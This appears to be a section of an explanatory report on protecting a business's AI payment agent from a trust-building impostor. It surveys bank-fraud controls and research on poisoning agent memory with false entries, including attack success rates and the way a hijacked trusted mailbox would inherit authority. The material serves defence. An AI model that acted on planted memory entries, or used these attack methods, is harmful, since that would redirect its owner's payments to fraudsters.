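The furniture maker could also wait ten working days before using new bank details. That delay hardly matters to someone who has already waited six weeks. It helps only if a person who would object finds out in time, so the company should immediately notify the supplier's older contacts. If the supplier's staff had a 10% chance of noticing the change each day, they would catch it within ten days about 65% of the time. If the notice went only to Holm, they would have almost no chance of noticing.

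Honest suppliers can usually accept payment into the old account while they wait. If that account has closed, someone with authority at the furniture maker can approve an exception after the usual checks, but an attacker will probably claim that it has closed.

Holm didn't ask for secrecy in the emails, but other attackers might. The owner can instruct the agent never to promise secrecy and to report any request for it. If one supplier in 10,000 is hostile, and secrecy is as strong a sign as it was in the survey of childhood relationships, only about one report in 940 would concern an attacker. The report should therefore tell the owner what happened without accusing anyone, and reports involving payroll or legal matters should go to someone entitled to see them.

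This rule depends on the agent recognising a request for secrecy, which an attacker can word indirectly or leave out. Notices about new bank details and changed permissions are more dependable because the software can send them every time, but people stop reading frequent notices. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud* suggests showing fewer warnings and saving them for high-risk payments, because repetition makes them less effective.

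### What helped people who already trusted the scammer

Banks have used delays, name checks and warnings for years, but there is limited evidence on each one. The largest recent evaluation covers a different policy, which since October 2024 has required British payment firms to reimburse most people tricked into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. This requirement gives the firms a reason to stop more scams.

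Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026) reports that in the first months of the policy, losses fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, and the number of scam payments fell by 12%. The falls were largest at the firms that had the most fraud beforehand, which suggests that the policy caused much of the change. Customers faced more obstacles when paying but showed no clear sign of using the system less. Some fraud may have moved to international transfers outside the policy, where losses rose by £39 million a year.

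These results don't show which controls worked. Frontier Economics didn't evaluate name checks or the 2024 law that lets banks hold suspicious payments for longer. The loss estimate also counts only payments that victims reported within six months, so the evaluation includes no conclusions about long-running scams, which are the most like Holm's.

After an Australian agency sent warning letters to people who might be victims, risky transfers fell by 75%, according to The Decision Lab's *Scam warning letters and risky financial transfers*. Some of those people would have stopped anyway, so the letters may not have caused the whole fall. The study also didn't establish which wording worked best.

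The FCA's 60 cases are the best evidence on victims who already trusted the scammer. They include only people who lost money, so they can't provide success rates, but they show why ordinary checks fail. Early payments were often small, and once a firm trusted a payee, it was less likely to flag later payments. In 42% of cases, victims gave the firm misleading explanations, often under the fraudster's influence, and one supplied fabricated documents.

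| Safeguard | What happened in the FCA's cases | Did it depend on the victim's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Holding payments for review | A firm held the last two of five payments to a new payee on one day and prevented further loss | Partly, since staff usually questioned the victim |
| Questions from staff | Some victims recognised the fraud, but in another case four interventions failed | Yes |
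| Repeated support | One firm made 11 calls over six weeks to help break the fraudster's hold | Yes |
| Help with checking | Reverse image searches and other online checks disproved some stories | Yes |
| Account limits | Firms restricted new payees and daily transfers when they had serious concerns | No |
| Police visits | Firms said these didn't always break the fraudster's influence | Yes |

When nothing else worked, one firm closed the victim's account. Limits and closures don't require the victim to change their mind, but they take away some of the victim's control over their own money. An agent doesn't have a person's claim to independence, so its owner can restrict it from the start without persuading it.

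### Memory that can't promote itself

An agent's memory needs similar restrictions, because filters can't reliably keep false statements out. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added plainly worded false statements to a memory system until they made up 1.2% of its contents. The agent's accuracy on a standard memory test fell from 85% to 30%. The system's filter was good at catching hidden commands, but it rejected none of the 360 false entries. The wording of a statement such as "I'm the finance director" doesn't show whether it is true.

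Other checks before saving have a similar weakness. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) has a language model assess a possible memory several times and saves it only if the average support is high enough. This could remove claims that the model invented, but Holm did write in his email that he is the finance director, so that claim would probably pass. Digital signatures don't solve the problem either, because they prove that an authorised component wrote an entry, not that the entry is true (*Proof-of-Execution Memory*, 2026).

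Louck's defence, TMA-NM, lets false statements into memory but limits what they can do. It labels each entry according to the channel it came from:

- An entry from the owner or a trusted tool can support an action.
- An agent's own note can inform its answers.
- An entry from an outsider can't support an action, though the agent may still mention it along with its source.

Summarising an entry can't raise its authority, as under the rule proposed by Xu and colleagues. Having a trusted tool repeat it can't either, and ten outside messages making the same claim count for no more than one. An outsider's information can lead to a payment only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the owner approves that exact payment. The approval works once, for one payee and amount, so nobody can reuse it for a different account.

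Louck tested this on eight models. With no defence, 84% of direct attacks succeeded, as did 68% of those that disguised where the information came from. With TMA-NM, neither kind of attack succeeded, and the agents still carried out every legitimate action that had proper confirmation. Waiting up to eight sessions between planting the entry and using it didn't help the attacker. These attacks worked 51% to 61% of the time on undefended agents and never worked on protected ones.

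Much of this success comes from the design, because the final check ignores the wording and the tests assumed that every source label was correct. If the owner had listed the supplier's mailbox as a trusted source, someone who took it over would inherit that status. Requiring a second source limits the damage. A patient attacker would also target the clerk who approves payments, so the approval screen should describe Holm as an unconfirmed sender and leave out the agent's praise.

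### Expiry and review

A memory from a legitimate source can still pass a source check after someone withdraws its authorisation, because its source label is still correct. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) studies such memories. The furniture maker would face this problem if the supplier's real finance director left and the agent kept treating her as if she still held the job.

One remedy is to let confidence fade. In a memory system by Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, an unused belief drifts towards complete uncertainty. If the agent is choosing between $k$ possible values, its confidence in one of them after $t$ days is

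$$p_t=\lambda^t p_0+\frac{1-\lambda^t}{k}.$$

Suppose the agent is 95% sure that Holm is the finance director, the only alternative is that he isn't, and $\lambda$ is 0.98. Its confidence falls to about 75% after 30 days and 57% after 90. Singh's tests never triggered this fading, so its practical benefit is unknown.

Holm could also prevent it by putting the title in his email signature, since each message would renew the belief. The clock should instead run from the last independent check. *MemGuard* (2026) stores the information this would need, including the result of each verification, the confidence in it and the time attached to the memory. However, it verifies the agent's records of past tasks, not people's job titles.

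Rechecking everyone would take a lot of work. Calling each of 300 suppliers twice a year would mean more than two calls per working day. The owner could avoid most of that work by checking a person's role only when an action depends on it. The review should also cover approved contacts, standing permissions and anything else the agent has changed outside its memory.

### Is an agent that never extends trust any use?

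People give a reliable colleague more freedom, and an agent that can't do the same may seem hardly worth having. Some of the evidence supports this. When Louck removed the ways for outside information to gain authority, attacks still failed, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%.

Discounting what outsiders say can do more harm. Singh capped how strongly the agent could believe a statement, based on its source. With the cap, 50 false statements from a low-trust source couldn't outweigh four true ones from trusted sources. But when the low-trust source was correcting a mistake, the agent's average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. Holm's invoice correction is this kind of message, and an honest supplier might send the same one. The cap also failed completely when a trusted tool repeated the false statements, unless the system tracked where they originally came from.

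Karunanidhi found a similar problem in a system that ranked memories partly by source. The default penalty for untrusted sources was too small to help. A larger penalty worked when trusted sources held the answers, but when only untrusted sources did, the agent found none of the evidence and its accuracy fell to about 4%.

The owner can avoid much of this downside by separating what the agent believes from what it is allowed to do. If Holm's delivery dates keep proving right, the agent can reasonably rely on them when planning production and answer his questions sooner. It can check his invoice correction against the order and fix the error. The agent can do all of this without letting him change where the money goes.

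This separation is imperfect because information also affects decisions. A false delivery date could lead the furniture maker to buy hinges elsewhere at a higher price. Louck's defence also doesn't stop false memories from influencing an agent's answers. The owner should let a good record count only where they could tolerate a mistake.

### Stopping Holm

With these safeguards in place, Holm can still be helpful, but his helpfulness gains him much less.

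| Time | What Holm does | Which safeguard applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Corrects an invoice | A check against the order | The agent accepts the correction because the order supports it |
| Week 2 | Says he is the finance director | Source labels in memory | The agent records that he said so, and he gains no authority |
| Week 4 | Asks for the payment schedule | Fixed permissions | The agent can't send it without the owner's approval |
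| Week 6 | Sends new bank details | Fixed permissions and out-of-band verification | The old account stays in place while a clerk phones the supplier |
| After a false confirmation | Waits for the change | A second source, a delay and notices | The bank or someone else at the supplier may object |
| After the change | Receives a payment | A limit on new accounts | He can't take more than the limit |

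If Holm is an impostor, or a stranger using a real employee's mailbox, the phone call in week six should expose him. The week-four rule might fail earlier, since a busy clerk could approve a request for a payment schedule without much thought. Holm would then have useful information but no money.

If he really works for the supplier and answers the call himself, the name check could still show that the account isn't the supplier's. If he has opened an account in a convincing name, a colleague who reads the notice has ten working days to object. If nobody objects, and the furniture maker limits payments to a new account to $500 in the first month, he gets $500 of Friday's $8,000. An honest supplier that had changed banks would have to wait for the other $7,500 or ask the owner to approve it.
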